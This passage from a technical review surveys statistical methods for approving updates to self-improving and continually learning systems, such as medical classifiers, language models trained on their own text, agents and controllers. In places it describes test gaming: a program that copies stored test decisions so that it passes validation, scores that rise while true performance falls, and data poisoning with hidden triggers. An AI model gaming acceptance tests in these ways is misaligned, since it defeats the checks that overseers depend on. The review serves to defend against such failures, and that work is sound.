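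The simulations scored classifiers on sensitivity, the share of ill patients detected, and specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. An update is acceptable relative to an earlier model if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one rises. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to even one previously approved version, so a slow decline eventually counts as an error even if each update is acceptable relative to the version just before it.

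They use this to define two error rates. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, here 15 time steps. The bad approval ratio divides that number by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks in the window. A benchmark is an approved model that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The ratio therefore allows more bad approvals when the software is improving. Dividing by the number of approvals instead would be easier to cheat, because a manufacturer could raise that number by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other. A similar ratio limits false benchmarks.

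Feng, Emerson and Simon compared six policies. The table gives the final sensitivity in two of their simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Adopt every update | no better than guessing | 0.711 |
| Test against the latest approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
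| Test against the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Limit the bad approval count | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Limit the bad approval ratios | 0.777 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. Every candidate was acceptable relative to the current model, but the measure that got worse alternated between candidates, so adopting any two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The policy that tested against the latest model adopted about nine updates over 200 time steps, and both measures fell by about seven points.

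In the second simulation, the candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Testing against the first model now did badly, because that model was so weak that even a candidate that had declined a lot compared well with it. The policy adopted about 42 updates in 100 steps.

The two policies with error limits avoided both failures by comparing each candidate with every model approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first comparison it fails. Each comparison can use the candidate's full error allowance, because the policy approves a bad candidate only if that candidate passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that is within the allowance, however many comparisons follow.

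The added caution delays good updates. In a simulation where the developer retrained a model on accumulating data for 40 steps, the policy that limits the count ended with a sensitivity of 0.952, close to the 0.958 from adopting every update. But its average sensitivity over the 40 steps was 0.825, compared with 0.922 from adopting every update. The error limits also assume that the ranking of the models stays roughly the same over time. When candidates were worse on average but better at certain times, the policy's average sensitivity was 0.687, lower than the 0.712 from never updating.

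Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that no automatic policy they studied can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

### When the population changes

A year later, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) dropped the assumption of a stable population. Its method adjusts how readily it approves updates. It starts with a family of approval strategies that differ in how much they rely on new versions and how much they rely on past performance to predict future performance. As labelled data arrive, it gives more weight to the strategies that have performed well.

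The deployed model can be a weighted average of several versions, and it can abstain and leave the case to a person. Abstaining counts as a fixed loss. The method gives a version weight only if a cautious estimate of its average loss is below that fixed loss plus a margin. Suppose the worst prediction has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.2 and the overall margin is 0.05. Then the expected average loss over the whole period is at most 0.25, even if every update the developer proposes is bad.

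In simulations and on real data, the method abstained more when drops in performance were common and approved good updates quickly when the data were stable. The bound requires a known limit on how much the population can change between time points, and a correct label for every case in the monitoring sample. It also covers only the average, so a bad month can go unnoticed if other months are good.

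### An error budget for the whole lifetime

If the conditions are stable, the operator can set one error budget for all the updates the system will ever attempt. Let $\delta$ be the total allowed chance of ever making a false adoption. The test for attempt $t$ then receives

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

The series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so the allowances add up to exactly $\delta$. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error, so the total risk never exceeds $\delta$, however many updates follow. The attempts don't have to be independent, and the developer may use earlier results to choose each candidate, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. Wu and colleagues also require the system to reserve each attempt's allowance before it reads any test results. A failed or interrupted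 attempt still uses up its share, and restarting the software must not reset the count.

The table shows how the requirements grow for $\delta = 5\%$. The third column uses the paired binomial method of Ma and Wu with three comparisons, and the last uses ZayxShawn's betting test.

| Attempt | Allowed error | Pairs without a difference needed to rule out a 5-point loss | Consecutive wins needed from the start |
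|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 117 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 207 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 297 | 32 |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of 10,000 between the first attempt and the hundredth, but the evidence needed grows only about threefold, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. An operator who can collect more data for later attempts can therefore keep testing updates for a long time.

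With a fixed amount of data per attempt, small improvements soon become hard to detect. Wu and colleagues calculate how often their test would adopt a candidate that wins 55% of the cases on which the two versions differ, given at most 512 such cases. The test would adopt it 28.7% of the time at a 5% error rate, but 4.6% of the time at the smaller error rate they allow for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would adopt it less than 15% of the time at that smaller error rate.

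The system will eventually stop adopting updates if, in addition, the data in each attempt are so limited that a good candidate is at most, say, 100 times as likely to pass as a worthless one. A good candidate's chance of passing attempt $t$ is then at most $100\,\alpha_t$. These chances add up to at most $100\,\delta$ over all attempts, so with $\delta = 5\%$ the system can expect to adopt no more than five updates in its lifetime. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit.

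Alpha-investing avoids this by restoring some of the allowance as testing continues. The policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon use some of the allowance whenever they start testing a candidate. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals recovers this amount once the test has left the window. The other policy also gains some for each new benchmark. This weakens the guarantee. For example, a limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 steps allows about two in 150 steps.

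A lifetime budget may also prevent errors that would have done little harm. In simulated runs of 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues compared it with a separate 5% test for each candidate. The budget reduced the share of runs with a false adoption from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%, but almost all of that reduction came from candidates that had no effect. The runs with a budget also ended with lower performance and used more data. A lifetime budget is therefore most useful where a single bad adoption would do great harm.

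### Using the same test data again

Testing each candidate update on fresh data keeps the statistics simple, but labelled cases are expensive. Reusing old test data is risky because developers, or the learning system itself, adapt to the results. After enough rounds, a candidate may score better on the test set without being better in general. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives an extreme example. A program could copy a sound method's decisions on every stored test case and approve everything else. It would pass the test, but in use it would approve every new case it should reject.

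One paper examined software that uses trial data to decide whether two drug products are equivalent, while a language model proposed changes to its decision rules. When every round tested the changes on the same simulated studies, 20% of the runs deployed a version that wrongly declared equivalence more than 5% of the time. With newly simulated studies in each round and a shrinking error budget, no run deployed a version that exceeded 5% on the tested scenarios, and the highest rate was 4.5%. The final versions still had 82% of the statistical power of an ideal rule that knew which updates were sound. The guarantee on the error rate covers only the kinds of study that the developers simulate. On other kinds, the rate occasionally exceeded 5%, reaching 5.8% at worst.

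The intrusion detector's operator can't use simulation and has to label real connections. One way to reuse labelled data is to limit what the developer learns from them. The reusable holdout, a method from 2015, adds random noise to the reported results. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, object that existing methods of this kind need immense datasets to give meaningful guarantees. Their own procedure reports only whether a candidate passed.

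If the developer learns only whether each candidate passed or failed, we can count every way the test set could have influenced the next candidate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build a test called REUSE. Suppose the developer proposes one candidate per round, and three of the first 19 have passed. Those passes and failures could have come in 969 different orders, and each order leads to one possible next candidate, with no further information from the test set. REUSE can therefore treat the 969 possible comparisons as if the developer had listed them in advance, and divide the error allowance among them.

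For a total allowance of 5%, REUSE leaves about six in a billion for round 20, compared with about one in 8,400 for the same schedule with fresh data. Because the evidence needed depends on the logarithm of the allowance, the reused test set has to be only about twice as large as a fresh one to detect the same gain in that round. This requires far less data than collecting 20 separate sets. However, nobody who develops candidates may see the scores or the failed cases, so they need separate data to find out what went wrong.

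In trials of 200 rounds each, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Up to 20.7% of the changes adopted under rival methods were not improvements. REUSE adopted no such changes, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's. The false adoptions therefore did little harm to accuracy, at least on this task.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover some of the lost sensitivity by moving a candidate's error allowance to later tests once that candidate passes. This is valid because the aim is to limit the chance of approving even one bad candidate. Approving a good candidate is not an error, and once a bad one has been approved, later errors don't add to that chance. The procedure can also account for similarities between successive candidates, since two nearly identical models tend to succeed or fail on the same test cases. In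 their experiments, these methods kept the error rate under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier approaches.

Such corrections do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, in a formal model where the test can run each program only for a limited time, the measured score can rise with every accepted update while the true score falls.

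### Checking results as they arrive

Repetition also causes errors within a single test if the operator checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look significant. In work by Sun, Zeng and Wang, a language model proposed this procedure for software that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping application. Daily checks raised the rate of launching useless features to 17%, and the validation step rejected the change. The model then proposed allowing an early launch only on very strong evidence and tightening the threshold on the last day, which kept the error rate within the limit.

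Anytime-valid tests, such as ZayxShawn's betting test, allow an unlimited number of checks. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so no stopping rule can raise the expected final stake above its starting value of 1. Let $p$ be the chance that the stake ever reaches 20, the level at which the candidate is adopted. An operator who stops at that point has an expected final stake of at least $20p$. So $20p$ cannot exceed 1, and $p$ is at most 5%.

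This covers repeated looks at one candidate, but not repeated attempts with new candidates. ZayxShawn also tried a correction across rounds but left it out because it was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. To cover all candidates over the system's lifetime, an operator can keep the betting test and raise the target from 20 to $1/\alpha_t$, which is about 33 for the first attempt and 3,290 for the tenth.

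*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* combines both ideas in a test for language agents that edit their own instructions and working limits. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the candidate is adopted if

$$L_k - \varepsilon W \ge -\tau$$

Here $L_k$ is a lower confidence limit on the candidate's average gain, valid at any stopping time, with an error allowance that shrinks with each attempt $k$. $W$ measures how far apart the two versions' scores are spread, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly a change in the agent is assumed to alter the tasks it will face. The subtraction allows for an improvement that disappears once the agent's behaviour has changed its environment. The tolerance $\tau$ is the loss the operator will accept. Each candidate is compared with the latest incumbent, so if $\tau$ is above zero, these losses can add up across updates.

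Each component has a published proof, but the paper leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent generates its own proposals and data. The correction also requires a known limit on $\varepsilon$. The agents in the paper's coding experiments ran without this test because it took too long, so their improved results don't show how well the test works.

### Which version to compare with

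If a candidate has to prove a gain, the latest incumbent is a suitable reference. Wu and colleagues show that, for one fixed measure of performance and a lifetime error budget $\delta$, there is then a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that performance never falls. The proof of a gain has to allow for chance. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a growing neural network that adopts a candidate whenever it scores strictly higher than the incumbent on the newest held-out data. This rule rejects any candidate that scores worse, but a candidate that is no better can still score higher by chance almost half the time.

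When a system has many skills, the operator can't require a proven gain on all of them and so has to allow small losses on old tasks. Whether those losses add up depends on which reference each update is compared against.

Ma and Wu give an example with an allowed loss of 0.05. If the reference is always the first version, the success rate can rise from 0.30 to 0.90 and then fall to 0.26. The last version passes because 0.26 is within 0.05 of 0.30, although the robot has lost almost everything it learned. If the reference is the latest incumbent, that collapse can't happen, but the rate can still fall from 0.90 to 0.85, then to 0.80 and lower, because each drop is within the allowed loss.

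Their solution is to raise the reference only after a certified improvement. When the system adopts a candidate, it checks the confidence interval for the difference between the candidate and the reference on each old task. If the whole interval is at or above zero, the candidate becomes the new reference for that task. Otherwise the old reference stays, even though the candidate is now the incumbent. Once the version with a rate of 0.90 has become the reference, no later version may fall below 0.85, however many updates follow. A candidate at 0.87 can enter service, but the system still compares the next one with 0.90.

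This step needs no extra trials because the acceptance test has already computed the interval. A single small gain may be too uncertain to raise the reference, but the old reference then stays in place, so several small gains can add up to one large enough to certify. Feng, Emerson and Simon instead compare each candidate with every approved version, which is stricter but requires more comparisons as the number of approved versions grows.

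The guarantee holds only while the distribution of tasks stays the same. If the floor under the robot becomes slippery, a success rate of 0.90 on the old floor is weak evidence of what any version can achieve now, and the operator has to define the comparison again. Ma and Wu also limit the number of stored references, and removing one ends the protection for its task. Their experiments don't show how much the method helps in practice, because the simulated policies often reached near-perfect success as soon as they learned a task. The method limits only losses in success rate, so changes in behaviour that don't affect that rate need separate limits.

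### Plans that regulators approve in advance

Regulators face the same choice of reference when they approve a series of future updates. *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* explains that changing a traditional medical device, such as a pacemaker, after sale may require further review by the US Food and Drug Administration. In 2019 the agency proposed a different route for software that learns. According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, a key feature was that manufacturers would file an algorithm change protocol with their original application. Feng, Emerson and Simon did their study because the proposal contained no specific designs for such a protocol.

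The agency now uses the term predetermined change control plan. Sun, Zeng and Wang suggest that their validation method could serve as the statistical part of such a plan. A plan that checks only that each update is not much worse than the latest version would permit bio-creep, even if the manufacturer followed it exactly.

Under the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment if its changes stay within limits set at the start. If those limits are only a fixed minimum level of performance, a system could improve far beyond that minimum and then lose the whole improvement while staying within the limits. A provider can prevent this by specifying in the original plan that each certified improvement raises the minimum for later updates.

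## Which data can fairly judge a candidate?

A careful statistical test can still adopt the wrong candidate if the test data come from conditions that will no longer hold after adoption. In a closed loop this is hard to avoid, because the incumbent helped to produce the data and the candidate will produce different data. Anderson illustrates the problem with two plants:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}$$

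The second plant has an extra lag of a tenth of a second. Suppose it is the real plant and a controller has learned the first one as its model. Under the same constant input, their outputs never differ by more than 8% of the final value. Under a controller that multiplies the error by a gain of 1, with a target of 1, the outputs stay within about 0.06 of each other, a difference that a little sensor noise would hide.

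At a gain of 100, the model predicts a fast, smooth rise to the target, but the real plant overshoots by nearly 60% and oscillates for more than half a second. If the plant had another lag of the same length, the loop would be unstable at any gain above about 24.

Anderson concludes that a model of a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm recommends may make the loop unstable. A designer who trusts the model has good reason to raise the gain, because in the first plant a higher gain always reduces the error and never causes overshoot. Records from the old controller seem to support this choice, since the model fits them well. Raising the gain in small steps, with new data after each step, reduces the risk of instability.

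### How feedback biases an estimate

Closed-loop data can be misleading even about the conditions in which the operator collected them. Suppose a plant multiplies its input $u$ by an unknown number $b$, and a disturbance $v$ adds to the output:

$$y = bu + v, \qquad u = r - ky$$

Here $k$ is the controller's gain and $r$ is a test signal that the engineer adds to the input. The controller reacts to the disturbance, so the input contains part of $v$ with its sign reversed. An estimator that looks only at $u$ and $y$ attributes this relation to the plant. If $R$ and $V$ are the variances of the test signal and the disturbance, ordinary least squares gives

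$$\hat b = \frac{bR - kV}{R + k^2V}$$

With a true value of $b = 1$ and a gain of $k = 2$, the estimates are as follows:

| Variance of the test signal, relative to the disturbance | Estimate of $b$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

Without a test signal, the estimate is $-1/k$, which describes the controller, not the plant. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same limit for plants with dynamics. More data make the estimate more precise but don't change its bias.

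Held-out data from the same loop don't reveal the mistake. When the two variances are equal, the true value of $b$ predicts the output with a mean squared error of $V$, while the wrong estimate of −0.20 has an error of only $0.2V$. The wrong estimate predicts better because the input contains information about the disturbance. That information helps predict what the loop will do, but doesn't help anyone choose a new input. An acceptance test based on prediction error would therefore select a model that gets the direction of the plant's response wrong.

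The example assumes that the disturbance lasts long enough for the controller to react to it, as gusts of wind do. Sensor noise that is unrelated from one reading to the next would cause no bias in a loop with a delay.

One remedy, the direct approach, estimates the plant from $u$ and $y$ as if there were no feedback, but adds a model of the noise. According to lecture notes from Linköping University, the bias is small if the noise model is accurate, the noise is weak compared with the input, or little of the input comes from noise fed back by the controller. The indirect approach uses the known controller to work out the plant from how the whole loop responds to $r$. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses the test signal as an "instrument", something that affects the input but is unrelated to the disturbance. In the example, dividing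 the covariance of $r$ and $y$ by the covariance of $r$ and $u$ gives exactly $b$, given enough data. This works only if the operator adds a test signal and records it.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extends the indirect approach to neural networks. The model contains a copy of the known controller connected to a trainable stable network. If the controller is stable and responds in proportion to small changes, every model of this form is stable when connected to it. In their experiments, the method identified unstable plants on which models without the guarantee diverged. The guarantee covers only the controller used to collect the data, not a new one, so Anderson's warning still applies.

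The intrusion detector has a related problem if analysts label only the connections it flags. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and the incumbent flags 800 of them. A candidate catches 700 of those 800 and 180 of the 200 that the incumbent missed, for a total of 880. On the labelled attacks, the incumbent scores 100% and the candidate 87.5%, so the test rejects the candidate even though it catches 80 more attacks. Labelling the random sample of unflagged connections suggested earlier corrects the comparison, provided that the operator weights each sampled connection by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

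### Language models that learn from their own text

When a language model trains on its own output, each update changes the text that the next update will use. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, measured this effect in Tandon and colleagues' design, which takes a training step after every 1,024 tokens. Each run covered 128K tokens (K = 1,024). The model first read 8K tokens of a book, then wrote 105 chunks of its own, pausing 15 times to be tested on later passages from the same book. The tests did not change the weights or the context.

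One version of the model kept every update. The control version also read what it had generated but discarded the resulting updates. The table shows how much more the first version's prediction loss rose over the run than the control's. Loss is in nats, and each extra nat means the model's probability for the correct next token falls on average by a factor of about 2.7.

| Model size (parameters) | Extra loss from keeping the updates | Fall in the probability of the correct token |
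|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.01 | 20-fold |
| 760 million | 6.00 | 400-fold |
| 3 billion | 0.40 | 1.5-fold |

The models had different training histories, so these figures don't show how the harm depends on model size. The harm also built up slowly. The two versions stayed close over the first 8K generated tokens, so a test of that length would have missed it.

The cause isn't specific to this design. Luo and colleagues also used a standard optimiser to update some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B, an open model. At the higher of two learning rates, the loss rose by 1.23 nats when the model learned from its own text, but fell by 0.17 nats when it learned from real text with the same settings. At a learning rate ten times lower, there was no clear harm.

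In the first experiment to find the cause of the harm, a frozen copy of the original model wrote all the text while a second copy learned from it. The second copy still trained on generated text, but its updates could no longer affect the text it trained on next. This removed 98.3% of the harm at the smallest model size and 98.8% at the middle one, so training on machine-written text did little damage by itself. The distance the weights moved didn't explain the harm either, because they moved further with the frozen writer than in the closed loop, and further still on real text, where prediction improved.

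The next experiment gave another copy of the model saved text from runs that had already deteriorated. Reading this text without learning from it raised the copy's loss by 1.61 nats, because the bad text stayed in its context. When the copy also kept its updates, its loss rose by 3.87 nats.

Luo and colleagues then compared keeping and discarding a single update, starting from identical weights and context. When the model had previously learned from its own text, keeping the update lowered its loss on the chunk the update came from by 0.035 nats but raised its loss on the next real passage by 0.038 nats. That increase grew from 0.006 nats early in the run to 0.113 nats late in it. An update can therefore improve prediction on its source text while worsening it on other text.

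The damage was also uneven. Learning from passages generated late in the runs did 0.75 nats of damage on average, but the median was only 0.006. The passages that did more than 0.5 nats of damage all came from 4 of the 24 source texts. An operator who checked a few typical passages could easily conclude that the updates were harmless.

Simple precautions reduced the harm but had drawbacks. Resetting the changeable weights every eight chunks removed about 94% of the harm, but kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text. When evenly spaced chunks of real text made up 31% of the stream, about 6% of the harm remained. The same amount of real text in bursts left about 60%, because the model then had long stretches of learning only from itself.

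### Testing the state that will enter service

The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, called Settlement, is an acceptance test on text that the model did not write. It forms the exact weights that would enter service, $W + \delta$, and compares their loss $L$ with that of the current weights $W$ on a real passage $q$. The system adopts the update $\delta$ if

$$L(q; W) - L(q; W+\delta) \ge 0$$

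The passage used to judge an update must not be the text that produced it. If several updates are waiting, the system tests each one with the updates it has already adopted in place.

This last rule matters because updates that help separately can do harm together. In one experiment, the system computed 113 updates from real text and tested each against the same starting weights, and all of them passed. It then adopted their sum without testing it, and the model's loss ended up 1.09 nats higher than with no updates.

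A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Its loss is the squared distance from the best value, and the weight starts at a distance of 1. An update that moves the weight 0.05 toward the best value reduces the loss from 1 to about 0.90, so it passes. But 113 such updates together move the weight by 5.65, far past the best value, and the loss rises to about 22. If the system tests each update on top of the earlier ones, it adopts the first 20, which reach the best value, and rejects the next.

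The table gives the results for the rules. Luo and colleagues measured harm on streams of generated text and benefit on separate streams of real text, both in nats. A negative benefit means that learning made prediction worse.

| Rule | Harm on generated text | Benefit on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every update | 1.56 | 0.034 |
| Test each update against the same starting weights, then adopt the sum | about 0 | −1.093 |
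| Test each update on top of those already adopted | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| Settlement, which also waits for new real text to test on | about 0 | 0.037 |

Someone who measured only harm on generated text would judge the second row perfect. Recomputing each update from the latest weights or scaling down the sum might also have prevented the failure, but Luo and colleagues tested neither.

In another experiment on real text, Settlement adopted 89 of 113 updates and improved prediction by 0.053 nats, compared with 0.045 from adopting all of them. On streams of generated text, it adopted only 22 of 936 updates at the smallest size and 18 of 312 at the middle size. It prevented nearly all the harm there, largely by rejecting most updates. Like Xie's rule for a growing network, it does not account for chance, so it can adopt updates that have no real effect.

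Luo and colleagues also tried the method on agents that learn from their own actions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent that kept every update bought exactly the right product in 10.5% of tasks, compared with 16.0% for an agent that kept none. An agent using Settlement, which here used the shop's reward as its score, accepted 10 of 180 batches of updates and reached 18.5%. However, the tasks used to test updates and to calculate the final score came from the same pool and may have overlapped. The ranking also depends on the choice of score. The agent that kept every update had the highest average reward, because the reward gives partial credit for products that match only some of the request.

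Luo and colleagues tried two update sizes in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. At each size, two of the three runs that kept every update failed all 134 new tasks. With Settlement, runs succeeded on 88% to 94% of these tasks, compared with an average of 87% without updates. Settlement clearly prevented a collapse, but it may not have made the agent better, because the difference from never updating was too small over all 274 tasks to establish a gain.

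### When a learned simulator is the judge

When real trials are slow or dangerous, developers may want to judge candidates in a simulator learned from data. Ma and Wu examined this with an object that moves a distance of $a - 0.35a^2$ after a push of strength $a$. Their simulator modeled the distance as proportional to the push and was trained on gentle pushes of 0.05 to 0.3, where the true curve is nearly straight. A search procedure then used the simulator to find a push that would move the object 0.65, with a tolerance of 0.06.

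A straight line fitted to the gentle pushes has a slope of about 0.92, so the simulator predicts that a push of 0.71 will move the object 0.65. The object moves only 0.53, missing the target by twice the tolerance.

After 256 attempts, with every push scored on the same 16 simulated targets, the simulator's predicted success rate for the chosen push was 40.8 percentage points above the true rate (95% interval about 26 to 54). Using new targets for each push did not help, and the gap was 41.9 points. New cases protect against a candidate that fits the quirks of one test set, but every case from this simulator contains the same error. When the true relation was a straight line, so the simulator had the right form, the gap was less than half a point.

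Scores from a simulator with the right form can be a very good basis for judging candidates. In the ten-task pushing simulation described earlier, Ma and Wu also tried adopting candidates on the learned simulator's scores alone. The final success rate was 98.4%, compared with 59.6% from paired trials with 2,000 episodes per update, and only 6 of the 223 adoptions broke the conditions. But the operator needs some real trials to find out whether the simulator is accurate enough.

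One might hope for a simplified simulator that overlooks some differences between policies but never reverses one. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that this is impossible for any sufficiently rich set of policies, such as one that includes every small variation of some policy. They call a simulator exploitable if, for some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

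$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward in the real environment and $\hat J$ is the same quantity in the simulator. If the simulator neither gives every policy the same value nor ranks them all exactly as the real environment does, such a pair must exist.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the real value and lowers the simulated one, then the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two values rise and fall together and must rank all policies alike. The result still holds if we consider only policies close to the best one. It doesn't imply that the simulator will misrank a particular candidate and incumbent, but a search for the highest simulated score tends to find policies that the simulator overrates, as it did for Ma and Wu.

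Bhamidipaty and colleagues also limit how large a reversal can be. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and about $h$ steps count towards the total. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, measured as total variation distance. Rearranging their bound shows that the simulator and the real environment can't both favour opposite policies by more than

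$$\varepsilon = \frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

With an error of 1% and a horizon of 10 steps, this is 0.83 out of a maximum total of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50 out of 100, so a simulator that is 99% accurate at each step may still be badly wrong about which policy is better. The results assume a finite number of states and actions.

Developers often keep simulated runs short to reduce the effect of the simulator's errors. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach and another that reduces the effect by using deliberately cautious objectives when a policy learns from recorded data. Neither approach removes the errors. It is safer to use the simulator only to choose which candidate to test, as Ma and Wu's acceptance test does.

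### Data that an adversary can influence

Someone may also corrupt the data on purpose, which is called data poisoning. The intrusion detector is an obvious target, since attackers produce some of the traffic it learns from.

Many defences against data poisoning assume that most examples are sound and look for the few that are unusual. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) observes that this assumption fits continual learning poorly. A model that learns from one batch at a time may receive a batch that comes entirely from an attacker, in which case the corrupt examples won't stand out. Some attacks also change the model's behaviour only when the input contains a hidden trigger, so a test on ordinary cases won't detect them.

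An attacker can also spread the change over many updates. Each batch then resembles a normal change in the environment, and each candidate differs little from the incumbent. Such an attack could have caused the toy detector's drop in threshold from 10 to 5 over fifty small steps. Comparing the candidate with a fixed earlier version would reveal the drop only if the test cases were sound.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats poisoning as a contest between an attacker and a learner that receives a series of tasks. It proposes a defence that checks tasks against one another and proves that learning still converges if the share of attacked tasks keeps shrinking. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can corrupt, say, one task in ten for as long as the system runs.

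If the test data come from the same stream as the training data, an attacker may influence both, and a poisoned candidate will do well on poisoned test cases. Suppose the attacker controls 5% of the cases in a paired comparison and can make the candidate win all of them. A candidate otherwise identical to the incumbent then appears to be five percentage points better. Collecting more data from the same source narrows the confidence interval around this false gain.

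If the operator knows that at most a share $p$ of the test cases is corrupt, the acceptance test can allow for it. To be sure of a true gain of $g$ on the sound cases, it has to demand a measured gain of

$$(1-p)\,g + p$$

For $g = 5\%$ and $p = 2\%$, this is 6.9%. But the operator rarely knows $p$, so it's usually better to keep some test cases from a source outsiders can't reach, such as attacks that the operator's own staff carry out. These cases go out of date as real attacks change, so the operator has to keep adding new ones.

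Luo and colleagues measured how well Settlement copes with wrong information about where text came from. They compared it with a simpler rule that keeps updates labelled as coming from real text and discards those labelled as generated. The simpler rule was slightly better when every label was right. As they corrupted more of the labels, its final loss rose while Settlement's hardly changed:

| Share of source labels that are wrong | Final loss, trusting the labels | Final loss, Settlement |
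|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.807 | 3.820 |
| 21% | 3.838 | 3.829 |
| 39% | 3.858 | 3.822 |
| 100% | 4.254 | 3.824 |

The difference at 21% could be due to chance. This experiment corrupted the labels but not the text, so it doesn't show how well Settlement would work against an attacker who writes the passages used for testing.

### Labels that the model supplies itself

Labels can be unreliable even without an attacker if the model supplies them itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains itself to give that answer more often. This lets the model learn from questions that come without answers.

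Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. The majority answer may be wrong by chance, in which case more votes will help. Or the model may be more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one, in which case more votes make a wrong majority more likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 65% of cases with 3 votes, about 88% with 33 and 98% with 101. Without outside information, a confident wrong majority generally can't be told from a confident right one.

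Training can then make the error worse, because each update rewards the popular wrong answer and increases its share of the next vote (*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. The paper's defence gives more weight to answers that an external tool has verified.

Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage from the first kind of error by updating the model more cautiously when the votes are split. They tested five models on six sets of questions. Training collapsed in 2 of the 30 combinations with their method, 3 with each of two other voting methods, and 11 with a method that rewards the model's confidence. Even in a run that didn't collapse, plain majority voting reduced one small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, whereas the cautious method raised it to 45.3%. Plain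 voting helped in many other combinations. For example, it raised another model's score on competition problems from 34.3% to 44.8%.

Gains like these are possible even though many of the labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on whether the errors across a batch push the model in a common direction. If they don't, they may largely cancel out. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without true labels works.

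Obtaining some true labels helps. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training collapsed much less when a selection rule chose some of the questions to receive true labels. The rule already had access to those labels, so a practical rule may do less well. Some runs still became unstable without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

An operator with only a few true labels has to divide them between training and testing. They matter more for the acceptance test. A model can sometimes learn from imperfect labels, but a test that scores a candidate by how often it agrees with its own majority answer would give a perfect score to a candidate that always repeats the same wrong answer.

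## When can one working controller safely replace another?

A candidate controller that has passed a fair test can still destabilise the plant when it takes over. The test usually runs the candidate from start to finish, but in service it starts from whatever state the previous controller left the plant in. If updates are frequent, the plant may not recover from one switch before the next.

### How two stable systems become unstable together

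Suppose two numbers describe the plant's error, and each of two controllers multiplies them by a fixed matrix at every step:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Either controller alone brings the error to zero, because both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.5, but the error can grow first. Starting from an error of (0, 1), matrix $A$ changes the first number to 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.63 over five steps, and the number keeps shrinking after that. Matrix $B$ has the same effect with the two numbers swapped. If $B$ takes over after one step of $A$, when the error is (2, 0.5), the next error is (1, 4.25), which $A$ can then enlarge again.

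| Steps under each controller before switching | Long-run change in the error over one full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.49 |
| 2 | × 4.12 |
| 3 | × 2.28 |
| 4 | × 1.01 |
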